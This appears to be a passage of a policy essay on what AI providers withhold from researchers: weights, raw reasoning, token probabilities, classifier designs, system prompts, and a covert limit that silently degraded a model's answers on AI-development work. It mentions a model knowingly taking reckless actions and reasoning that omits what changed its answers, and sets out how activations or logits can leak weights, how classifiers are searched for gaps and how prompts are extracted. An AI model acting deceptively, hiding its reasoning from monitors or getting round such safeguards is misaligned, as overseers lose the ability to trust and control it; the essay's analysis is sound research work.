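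That loss has probably shrunk. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, so researchers can now study the internals of an open model that does most of what a recent closed one does. They still can't study the internals of a specific closed model. For example, Anthropic reports from its interpretability work that Mythos 5 is aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. An outsider can't check this claim by questioning Mythos 5 through an API or by examining an open model's activations.

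### Can structured access replace a copy?

Structured access, as Toby Shevlane defined it in 2022, must prevent users from doing harm with a system and from modifying or copying it to get around the controls. Bucknall and Trager propose a research API based on this approach. Researchers could see which model they were using and how the developer had trained it, get token probabilities, fine-tune models, and use old versions and families of related models. The proposal leaves out access to weights and activations because these are sensitive and because the methods that use them were still immature in 2023. It would therefore help many evaluators and alignment researchers but few interpretability researchers.

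De facto white-box access, a term from Casper and colleagues, goes further by letting researchers run any analysis on the developer's machines. The table compares the main options.

| Study | Ordinary API | Proposed research API | Developer's machines, any analysis | Own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | If offered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
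| Fine-tuning for hidden abilities | If offered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient-based attacks and probes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating a study after the developer withdraws the model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Publishing an altered model for others to build on | No | No | No | Yes |

A developer that lets researchers read a model's activations cannot easily prevent them from copying the model. One step in a neural network multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce *y* = *Wx*. If *x* has 5,000 numbers, a researcher who can read *x* and *y* in 5,000 sufficiently different cases can put the *x* values in the columns of a table *X* and the *y* values in the matching columns of a table *Y*, then calculate *W* = *YX*⁻¹. Each token of text supplies one case, so a long document might be enough to recover *W*. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access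 to activations could approximately infer a model's weights in this way.

A safer interface could run the researcher's analysis and return only the result. For example, she might submit a probe and get back its accuracy, a single number that reveals little about *W*. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Researchers who need more freedom could work in a secure room at the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Employees already handle the weights under confidentiality agreements, and Casper and colleagues suggest that a few auditors under similar rules might pose no greater risk.

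With enough engineering, structured access could restore most of the white-box research that outsiders lose when weights are withheld. It does much less to keep that research independent, because the developer decides who gets access, which requests to allow, how long a model stays available and how much to charge. The developer may also see the tests in advance, and Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

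Someone other than the developer could set the terms of access. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board separate from the company's own research, or an independent organisation that sits between companies and researchers. They warn that a carelessly designed organisation could itself concentrate power in the leading companies. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes when a developer thinks a request would leak too much. Such a board could overrule a refusal, but it couldn't give researchers permanent access, as a downloaded copy would, unless it also held the weights.

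### Security reasons and commercial reasons

Developers often give commercial and safety reasons together. When OpenAI declined to publish GPT-4's size, hardware and training methods in 2023, it cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Both reasons can be sincere, and a company that profits from secrecy may still be right about the danger, so outsiders should check whether its conduct fits the reasons it gives.

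How a developer treats its old models can help show whether it withholds weights for security or commercial reasons. A security reason should weaken once people can download something equally capable, whereas a commercial one can last as long as the weights reveal anything useful to a rival. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 126 and lists it as available only through an API. Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scores about 26 points more, over three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Releasing GPT-4 now seems unlikely to add much danger. OpenAI might have other reasons to keep it closed, such as hiding its design, avoiding lawsuits over text the model memorised, or saving the effort of a release.

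Releasing a weaker model reveals less about a developer's motives. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5. Epoch scores the open model at 141 and GPT-5 at 150, while DeepSeek's open R1 model from May 2025 scores 142. Releasing gpt-oss-120b added little general capability to what people could already download and posed little threat to GPT-5's sales, so it is consistent with both caution and commercial interest.

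A company's response to requests for supervised access can help show whether it is withholding weights to prevent misuse or to protect its business. Fear of misuse is a reason not to hand out copies, but a much weaker reason to refuse a vetted researcher who would work in a secure room. If the company turns away university researchers who pose no security risk, or rejects people mainly because they work for rivals, it is probably protecting its business. Casper and colleagues cite Google's 2021 lobbying over the European Union's AI law, in which the company claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Inspectors can read code in confidence, so the danger of public release doesn't explain Google's objection.

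Outsiders can also check whether a company protects its weights as carefully as its warnings imply. If a developer calls its weights too dangerous to share but spends little on preventing theft, it is not acting as if it believes its own warning. Readers of Anthropic's statement about state actors can at least compare the danger the company describes with the protection it claims to have.

Protecting revenue is a legitimate reason to withhold weights, since a company that can't recover its training costs may not train another model. But it justifies less secrecy than a serious risk of misuse does. It justifies refusing copies to competitors, but not stopping an auditor from running a probe on the company's own machines and publishing the probe's accuracy, since that would lose the company few sales.

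A developer could make its reasons easier to check by naming its conditions for release in advance. It might promise to publish a model's weights once a downloadable model performs as well on specified cyber and biology tests. If the developer still refused after that, outsiders would know that cyber and biology risks weren't its only reason.

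## What may a provider keep confidential besides the weights?

According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, anyone who runs gpt-oss-120b on their own computer can read the model's full reasoning, but OpenAI withholds the full reasoning of its hosted models. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can hide little about how the model reaches an answer. A developer that keeps the weights confidential has to decide what else to withhold, and its reasons vary from item to item.

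| Item | Main reasons for withholding it | What research loses | A narrower restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning text | Rivals could train on it, and users could see unsafe text | Tests of whether a model's stated reasoning can be trusted | A capped amount for vetted researchers who agree not to train on it |
| Output probabilities | They reveal the model's width and help rivals copy it | Cheap measurement of rare answers and cheap checks for changes | Probabilities for the top few tokens, with full lists for vetted researchers |
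| Workings of safeguard classifiers | Attackers could search for gaps in private | Explanations of individual refusals | Public topics and error rates, with confidential tests of the rest |
| System prompts of chat products | Attackers and rivals could exploit them | Knowing whether the prompt or the model caused a behaviour | Dated public text without the security details, or a confidential audit |
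| Customers' conversations | The provider owes customers confidence | Studies of how people really use a model | Totals for large groups, and conversations that users donate |
| Legally privileged material | Clients must be able to speak freely to lawyers | Little, if the underlying facts are available | Disclosure of the facts without the legal advice |

### Reasoning text

OpenAI set the pattern for hiding a model's reasoning with o1, which it released in preview in September 2024. It trained o1 to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) printed this reasoning for a few sample problems but said that users would see only a summary. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, developers on the API paid for every token of reasoning and didn't get even the summary.

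OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model as reasons for hiding the model's full reasoning from users. If the reasoning shows how the model really reaches its answers, OpenAI's staff can read it for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This requires that OpenAI not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, because the model might learn to leave a bad plan out of the text and still follow it. But reasoning without that training may contain things OpenAI doesn't want users to read, so it shows them a summary.

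This argument supports hiding the reasoning from the public more than from researchers. A company that shows raw reasoning to millions of customers will feel pressure to clean it up, while a few dozen vetted readers would create much less pressure, unless one of them published an embarrassing passage. The commercial reason is "competitive advantage", which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train on the reasoning. As a developer who builds on these models, he objected to the decision.

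The main American providers now have similar policies on showing a model's reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, its API returns only the final answer by default, but developers can turn on summaries of the reasoning. OpenAI also makes summaries optional and may require organisations to verify their identity before getting them from the latest models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. When Anthropic introduced summaries with Claude 4, it told customers in *Extended thinking* to contact the sales team in the rare cases where they needed the full text. Now, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text, and a different model writes the summary.

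Hidden reasoning is a particular problem for researchers who study whether reasoning can be trusted. Suppose a researcher asks a model 500 exam questions and adds a wrong answer, attributed to a professor, to each prompt. On 200 questions, the model switches to the professor's answer. If the raw reasoning mentions the professor in only 80 of those cases, then in the other 120 the model left out what changed its answer, and anyone monitoring its reasoning would have missed it. If she can read only summaries, and 50 of them mention the professor, she can't tell whether the model or the summariser left the professor out of the other 150.

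OpenAI's case for monitoring depends on the reasoning being "faithful and legible", which outsiders can't test on its hosted models. They can test it on gpt-oss, but the result may not hold for a newer, larger model. Contracted evaluators also need the reasoning. Charnock and colleagues point out that it can help them tell a refusal or poor effort from a real limit on the model's ability.

Some measures that protect the hidden reasoning also affect experiments. A researcher studying an AI agent might edit one earlier tool result and rerun the next step to see whether the model's behaviour changes. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI guards against copying by removing the model's stored reasoning after such an edit. The rerun then differs from the original in two ways, so she can't attribute a change in behaviour to her edit alone. OpenAI's API can report the removal and the reason for it. Some of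 Anthropic's newer models may reject the edited request with an error. But when a researcher switches to a model that can't read the earlier reasoning, Anthropic's API drops that reasoning without an error, so she has to know this from the documentation.

### Is distillation a good reason for secrecy?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can use it to copy abilities it did not pay to develop. Reasoning text is especially useful for this. A model trained on the statement that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 gets one fact, while the working (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21) gives it a method it can use on other numbers.

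The laboratories have published some evidence that rivals do this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's breakdown, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, MiniMax held over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax mainly wanted examples of coding and of coordinating agents.

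Anthropic has since made larger claims. It attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation that targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of a report in The Hacker News. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the American companies' allegations.

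Nathan Lambert complains in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic hasn't given enough facts to make its claims fully believable, or explained why it can't prevent the copying. He guesses that reasoning models are deeply inclined to write out their reasoning, and that a company could fully suppress this only by making the model less intelligent. If so, he argues, Anthropic would get more sympathy from researchers by admitting this. An analysis in Just Security, by contrast, considers it clear that China's progress did not come from engineering alone.

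A count of exchanges indicates how much text the rival collected, but not how much that text improved its model. DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the February total, but those exchanges could have improved its model a lot or hardly at all. Anthropic could provide better evidence by training the same small model with and without a comparable set of Claude's outputs and publishing the difference in scores. It could do this without exposing its methods for catching fraudulent accounts.

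It is also unclear how much hiding the reasoning helps. Anthropic had already replaced full reasoning with summaries on its newer models when it detected these campaigns. The attempts to extract the hidden text suggest that rivals value it, which supports hiding it, but they could still learn a lot from ordinary answers. OpenAI wrote in a letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, that Chinese companies had moved beyond extracting reasoning to more elaborate methods. Rivals can also buy logs of other people's conversations.

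Critics, including Computer Weekly, reply that the American laboratories trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware cites a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its models. The charge weakens the companies' moral complaint, but distillation could still cost them revenue.

Even if the threat is serious, providers don't have to ban all access to raw reasoning. A study like the one with the professor's hints might need 2,000 samples of reasoning. The smallest campaign Anthropic described in February was 75 times that size. A provider could therefore give a university 2,000 samples under an agreement not to train on them and lose little. That limit would have to apply to each verified institution rather than each account, because the owner of 24,000 fraudulent accounts could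 otherwise collect 48 million samples.

### Output probabilities

Token probabilities look harmless, but they reveal something about the model's design. In its last step, a language model turns a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, into a score for each of the *v* tokens in its vocabulary. It does so by multiplying *h* by a table of weights *W* with *v* rows and *d* columns:

*z* = *Wh*

Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the *d* columns of *W*. Each list contains *v* numbers, but the lists can vary in at most *d* independent ways, however many responses a researcher collects.

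Consider a toy model with five tokens (*v* = 5) and two internal numbers (*d* = 2), whose table has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1). Its scores are

*z* = (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₁ + *h*₂, 2*h*₁ + *h*₂, *h*₁ − *h*₂)

If one prompt produces the internal numbers (3, 1), the scores are (3, 1, 4, 7, 2). A second prompt that produces (1, 2) gives the scores (1, 2, 3, 4, −1). A third that produces (5, 0) gives (5, 0, 5, 10, 5), which is twice the first list minus the second. An outsider who sees only the scores will find that every other list is also a combination of the first two, and can conclude that *d* is 2.

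An API that returns log probabilities reveals the same pattern. At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of each token's probability is its score minus a constant that is the same for every token in the list. In a real model, *v* may be 100,000 and *d*, the model's width, several thousand. The width gives a good hint of the model's total size.

Two groups showed in 2024 that API access can reveal a commercial model's width and part of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada (width 1,024) and Babbage (width 2,048), up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. They also found but didn't publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta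 estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width to be about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before they published, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Neither group stole a whole model, and nobody could run GPT-3.5 Turbo from its last layer, which is a small part of the weights. The leak mainly threatens trade secrets such as the model's size. Probabilities also make distillation more efficient, since they show a rival how the model rated the tokens it didn't choose, which the text alone doesn't reveal.

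Researchers who lose the probabilities need many more requests to measure rare answers or detect a change in a model. They also lose a way to identify the model, because the pattern that reveals *d* works as a signature. In the toy model, the fourth score always equals twice the first plus the second. A later response of (3, 1, 4, 6, 2) would break that rule, which would show that the last layer had changed. A new system prompt would alter *h* but not the rule. Finlayson and colleagues therefore suggest that providers could treat the leak as a feature, since it lets customers check for some kinds of update.

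A provider could protect most of its secrets by returning probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and limiting the settings that let customers probe the others. Those five probabilities would be enough for many benchmarks and for monitoring that takes little compute. Researchers who need full lists could get them under a confidentiality agreement, with a cap on requests. If a provider has already published a model's size and design, protecting them is no longer a reason to restrict the probabilities, although preventing distillation may be.

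### Safeguard classifiers

A provider can keep the details of how a safeguard classifier works confidential while disclosing that it exists, which topics it covers and how often it makes mistakes. Researchers can use these disclosures to interpret their results, and an attacker gains much less from them than from knowing how the classifier works.

Interconnects quotes Anthropic's list of the topics on which Opus 4.8 would take over from Fable 5. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions with a handover measures how often the filters act, but not how often they are wrong. Suppose 100 of every million requests are malicious, and a filter stops 99% of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It will stop 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of what it stops is harmless. Researchers need the error rate for their own field, because a virologist's ordinary questions look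 more dangerous than a historian's.

The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. His principle became the standard objection to "security by obscurity", the practice of relying on a secret design. Designs tend to leak, and replacing one takes much longer than replacing a key. An open design also gets more scrutiny from people who might find its flaws before attackers do.

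The principle fits a classifier imperfectly because a classifier has no key. A 128-bit cipher key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and knowing how a well-designed cipher works doesn't help an attacker find the right one. A classifier makes decisions with learned weights that will always misjudge some requests, and anyone with a copy can search for those requests in private.

Suppose a classifier misses one in 1,000 reworded versions of a forbidden request. An attacker who tries 1,000 versions against a copy on her own computer has a 63% chance of finding one that gets through. If she has to use the API and the provider bans her account after 20 blocked requests, her chance is about 2%. Keeping the classifier confidential helps less if she can easily open new accounts, and Anthropic alleges that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

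Kerckhoffs's principle still applies to the topics a filter covers. Anyone can discover that a filter covers virology by asking a few questions about viruses, so a provider gains almost nothing by hiding that. If the provider keeps the filter's workings secret, outside testers need to make up for the lost scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with access to classifiers could learn ways around them, and that a leak would help attackers. They suggest safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and access to only the information an evaluator needs. An auditor could submit 10,000 labelled requests, receive the classifier's decisions and publish the error rates for each topic without needing the classifier's weights or training examples. The case for hiding how a filter works doesn't justify hiding when it acts, because an attacker who gets a refusal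 already knows that something stopped her.

### System prompts

Companies have two main reasons to hide the system prompt of a chat product. The prompt may contain design work that a competitor could copy, and it may help an attacker plan a prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the model mistakes for legitimate instructions. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, accept that these reasons partly justify secrecy, but they also found instructions that users would want to know about.

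A review of 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial products found that almost every product had at least one instruction that protected users, but about 40% also had at least one that worked against them. One prompt instructed the model never to say that it was an AI language model. Another instructed it to use users' personal information in its answers without explaining that it had access to that information. A researcher who saw only the chatbot's answers might blame the model's training for either behaviour and wrongly expect it in every product built on the same model.

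Anthropic's products averaged 62.3 protective instructions and almost no problematic ones. That is a good result, but counting instructions favours long prompts, and one well-written rule may protect users better than ten weak ones. Anthropic also publishes the prompts for its apps, so its staff know outsiders will read them.

Few companies do the same, so researchers who study other products often have to rely on leaked prompts, or on text that users got the model to repeat. Lin and colleagues cite exposed prompts for xAI's Grok, including one with an instruction to act as a "crazy conspiracist". Their collection covers 88 products, so it probably includes many unofficial copies.

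Extracted copies of a system prompt can mislead. A model asked for its instructions may invent some or leave some out, and an undated copy may describe a version the company has replaced. If several people extract the same long text in separate conversations, the model probably didn't invent it, but the text may still be incomplete. Publishing the prompt would make studies that rely on these copies more accurate, and researchers would no longer have to break a product's rules to do them.

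A company could publish each version of its prompt with a date and remove only the passages that would help an attacker, such as the details of an internal tool. It should mark where it removed them. Publishing wouldn't add much danger if the prompt is likely to leak anyway, and a product is not very safe if its safety depends on keeping the prompt secret. For companies that won't publish, Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review prompts in confidence before launch and publicly certify those that meet a standard. Because a company can rewrite a prompt in minutes, a certificate would need to identify the exact version and expire when the text changes.

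### Customer data and privileged material

A provider can choose to reveal its own reasoning traces or filter designs, but it has less freedom to reveal customers' conversations because it owes confidentiality to the people who wrote them. The same is true of some system prompts. If a bank writes the system prompt for a chatbot it builds on OpenAI's API, OpenAI shouldn't publish that prompt without the bank's permission.

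This confidentiality limits research, because benchmarks can't show what people really ask, how often filters interrupt legitimate work or which mistakes users fail to notice. Wan and colleagues found that companies were especially secretive about how people use their models and what effects that use has. A company's duty to its customers explains why it won't publish their conversations, but it could publish totals without breaching that duty. For example, it could report that its filters stopped 3% of biology requests in March without revealing any of them.

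Totals can reveal information about a single customer when a group is small. Suppose a provider reports that it blocked 1,204 requests from all hospitals and 1,150 from hospitals other than teaching hospitals. If it has only one teaching hospital as a customer, anyone can work out that the hospital had 54 blocked requests. The provider can avoid this by publishing totals only for groups above a minimum size and checking that nobody can subtract one total from another to find a single customer's figure. Researchers who need the text of conversations can ask users to donate them, though volunteers may not be typical users.

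Researchers are also customers, and they benefit when a provider keeps their prompts confidential. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, decided not to let Anthropic store its private test questions. If a provider shared stored prompts freely, even with other researchers, people who write such tests would have more reason to avoid it.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, and in English and American law it belongs to the client. If a law firm puts a draft opinion into a chatbot, the AI company has no right to give up the client's privilege, however useful the conversation might be to a researcher. The company can choose to disclose advice from its own lawyers, because it is the client. It may still refuse, since disclosing one document can force it to hand over related ones in a later lawsuit.

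Attorney-client privilege covers legal advice but not the facts behind it. If a company sends some requests to a weaker model and its lawyers write a memo about the practice, the company can withhold the memo. But telling a lawyer about the substitution doesn't make the substitution itself privileged, so the company would need another reason not to tell researchers which model answered them.

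## May a provider limit researchers' use without telling them?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately weakened some of the model's answers without telling the people who received them. It had announced the practice in the model's system card, and researchers objected within hours. By the end of the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible. It explained why it had hidden the limit and why it changed course, so outsiders can judge both the argument for a covert limit and the damage it does.

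### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that Fable 5's new classifiers covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic promised that users "will be informed whenever this occurs", in a passage that Interconnects quotes. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it had become more confident in its guardrails.

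The launch post left out a fourth area, "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic described it only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that prepare and feed in text for the main stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

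Willison (2026) quotes the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make it less effective, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The passage gives three examples of how Anthropic might do this. It could modify the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees. It could also use a steering vector, which changes the model's internal activity as it runs. If *h* is the list of numbers at some point inside the network, the software replaces it with

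*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *v* is a direction associated with some behaviour and *α* sets how hard to push. To find *v*, an engineer might take the average activity when the model answers vaguely and subtract the average when it answers in detail.

The last example, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a common version, the software replaces a table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. If *W* is 5,000 by 5,000, it holds 25 million numbers, while an add-on in which *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows holds 80,000. A provider can switch the add-on on for one request and off for the next. It isn't clear from the passage which methods Anthropic used or how much weaker the answers became.

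Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes the original limit as a switch to a less capable model, but the passage Willison quotes rules that out. The difference matters to researchers because a substitute model has a name and published scores, whereas outsiders had no scores for a weakened Fable 5.

### Objections to the limit, and to hiding it

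Some critics objected to Anthropic restricting AI research at all. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model to build better ones while hindering everyone else, so AI would advance anyway and power would become more unequal. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Howard proposed instead that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier work, but everyone else should be free to. Howard thought this would stop the frontier from advancing. It would hold back the leader, but a rival could still advance the frontier by using the model to overtake it.

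The Batch made a related complaint in *Behold Mythos!*, comparing Anthropic's policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with Microsoft's. This objection applies even if Anthropic tells users about every request it restricts.

Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the White House on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade the model's work on machine learning without telling the user. He also warned that the policy would help people who argue that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

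Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, made both complaints. In Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic had the right to use openly labelled filters for biology and cyber, though he found them sensitive. He asked why AI research didn't have a similar labelled filter, and wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his own field.

The policy also affected people whose requests Anthropic may never have interfered with. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes 24 hours of conversations with many friends who worked on AI safety. Almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the limit, and they were very reluctant to use Fable 5. One person's friends are a poor sample, but their uncertainty is easy to understand because training a model to be safer uses much of the same code as training it to be more capable.

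### What Anthropic said in its defence

Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company argued that technical safeguards would hold back the people most willing to break that rule. It also worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. After the backlash, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies led in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Anthropic didn't want Claude to help adversaries narrow that lead, for example by optimising their chips.

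Some of these may be good reasons to restrict certain requests, but they aren't reasons to hide the restriction, because a rival who is openly refused gets no more help than one who gets a weakened answer. The terms of service are also a poor guide to what Anthropic was restricting. The LessWrong post points out that the clause in Anthropic's consumer terms is broad enough to cover almost any AI research, so a student who read it could not have known which of her requests the safeguards would affect.

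Anthropic explained its reasons for secrecy when it apologized. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes a statement from the company's developer account. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and told users that they should have visibility into the safeguards and the reasons for them.

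### What changed, and what did not

According to Understanding AI, Anthropic announced the reversal late on 10 June, about a day after the release. It revised the system card on 11 June. Requests about frontier development would now get the same treatment as requests about biology or hacking.

| | Biology and cyber filters | AI-development limit at launch | AI-development limit after the change |
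|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers a flagged request in the apps | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | Opus 4.8 |
| What happens on the API | Refusal, or fallback if the developer has turned it on | Fable 5 answers, deliberately weakened | Refusal, or fallback if the developer has turned it on |
| What the user learns | That it happened, and the category on the API | Nothing | That it happened, and the category on the API |
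| Where Anthropic first described it | Launch post and system card | System card only | Public statements, then the revised card |

The change interrupted users more often. An Anthropic spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. One commenter on the LessWrong post had already been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the work well enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice.

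The revised card's changelog lists Anthropic's edits, including the removal of a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards. The new section 1.5 repeats that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but it gives no figure to replace the 0.03%. Researchers can now see when the limit affects them, but they know less about how often it affects researchers overall. The original wording is still available in quotations such as Willison's.

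In Section 7.6, on model welfare, Anthropic confirms that the covert safeguards modified the model's abilities while it was running. Early prototypes made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly, with what Anthropic describes as apparent distress. Anthropic reports that the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version than without safeguards. Critics called the policy sabotage, though nothing in the card indicates that Anthropic planted errors in people's work. But the prototypes show that this kind of limit can disrupt a model's reasoning as well as make its answers less detailed.

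The reversal addressed the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Lambert credited Anthropic with acting quickly but thought it had not fully repaired the trust it had broken. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether.

### How small is 0.03% of traffic?

Anthropic offered its estimate as reassurance, and for most customers it was. Its two figures also imply that the limit could affect a large share of the work of those it did touch. Let *t* be the affected share of all traffic, *o* the share of organisations affected, and *k* the number of times more traffic those organisations send than the average customer. If all the affected traffic comes from them, the share of their own traffic that the limit affects is

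*t* / (*ok*)

Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers that each send 1,000 requests a day, or 10 million in total. A limit that affects 0.03% of requests weakens 3,000 answers a day. If those requests all come from 0.1% of customers, then ten organisations, which together send 10,000 requests a day, get weakened answers to 30% of their requests.

They probably send more than an average customer (*k* > 1), because companies that build AI models tend to use them heavily. If they send ten times the average, the share falls to 3%, and at a hundred times, to 0.3%. Anthropic gave no figure for their volume, so outsiders can't tell which share is right. It did say "fewer than" 0.1% of organisations, and if the true figure was 0.05%, each of these shares doubles.

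An organisation's average can also understate the effect on its researchers. Suppose 3% of a laboratory's requests get weakened answers, and all of those requests come from the tenth of its staff who train models. If everyone there sends the same number of requests, those people get weakened answers to 30% of theirs.

People who know that a covert limit exists may also blame it for failures it didn't cause. Suppose it weakens the model on 3% of a researcher's requests, and the model succeeds on 80% of her normal requests and 60% of the weakened ones. Out of 10,000 requests, 1,940 normal ones and 120 weakened ones fail. Only about 6% of her failures come from weakened requests, and half of those would have happened anyway, but she can't rule out the limit as the cause of any particular failure. If the provider told her which 300 requests were weakened, she could rule it out for the other 9,700.

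### Substitutions at other companies

OpenAI has also passed users' requests to models they didn't choose. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. Users who had picked GPT-4o noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. In February 2026, OpenAI warned users of its coding tool Codex that requests to GPT-5.3-Codex might go to the older GPT-5.2 if its systems detected a possible cyber risk.

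Both practices were public, and neither announcement described weakening the model the user had chosen. A notice that appears only on request is still awkward for research. A psychologist studying how ChatGPT responds to grief would have to ask after every message which model had answered, and her questions would become part of the conversation she was studying.

Anthropic had faced a similar complaint earlier in 2026, when developers said that quiet changes to Claude Code had made the tool worse, according to Goldman. That dispute was about product changes, not a limit on a particular kind of research. It is hard to say whether other companies have used covert limits like the one in Fable 5, because researchers found out about that limit from Anthropic's own documentation, and an undocumented one would be much harder to find.

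### Is it enough to publish the policy?

Anthropic published the policy but kept each use of the limit secret. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) examines when governments may do this. Some public policies work only if officials keep part of them secret, but citizens can't hold officials to account for what they can't see. Thompson argues that a secret can be legitimate if the decision to keep it is public, so that people can debate whether the secrecy is worthwhile. For instance, a town can vote openly to use unmarked police cars without publishing where they will be each day.

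Anthropic met part of this standard by disclosing the limit's subject, purpose and estimated size, along with some possible methods. The disclosure also worked as Thompson would hope, since people read the policy, argued about it and got it changed within two days. If Anthropic had published nothing, the limit might have lasted for months.

The disclosure did not ensure that the people affected would find out. Someone who read only the launch post would have learned that classifiers covered three areas and that Anthropic would always tell users when the classifiers acted. She would have had no reason to look for a fourth area where it would not tell them. A sentence that a determined reader could find is not enough to allow public debate about a secret restriction.

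In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) distinguishes deep secrets from shallow ones, which can help describe this failure. A secret is deep if outsiders don't know it exists, so they can't ask about it, challenge it or guess what it contains. It is shallow if they know it exists and have some idea what it contains. Secrets can fall between these extremes, depending on how many people know, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out.

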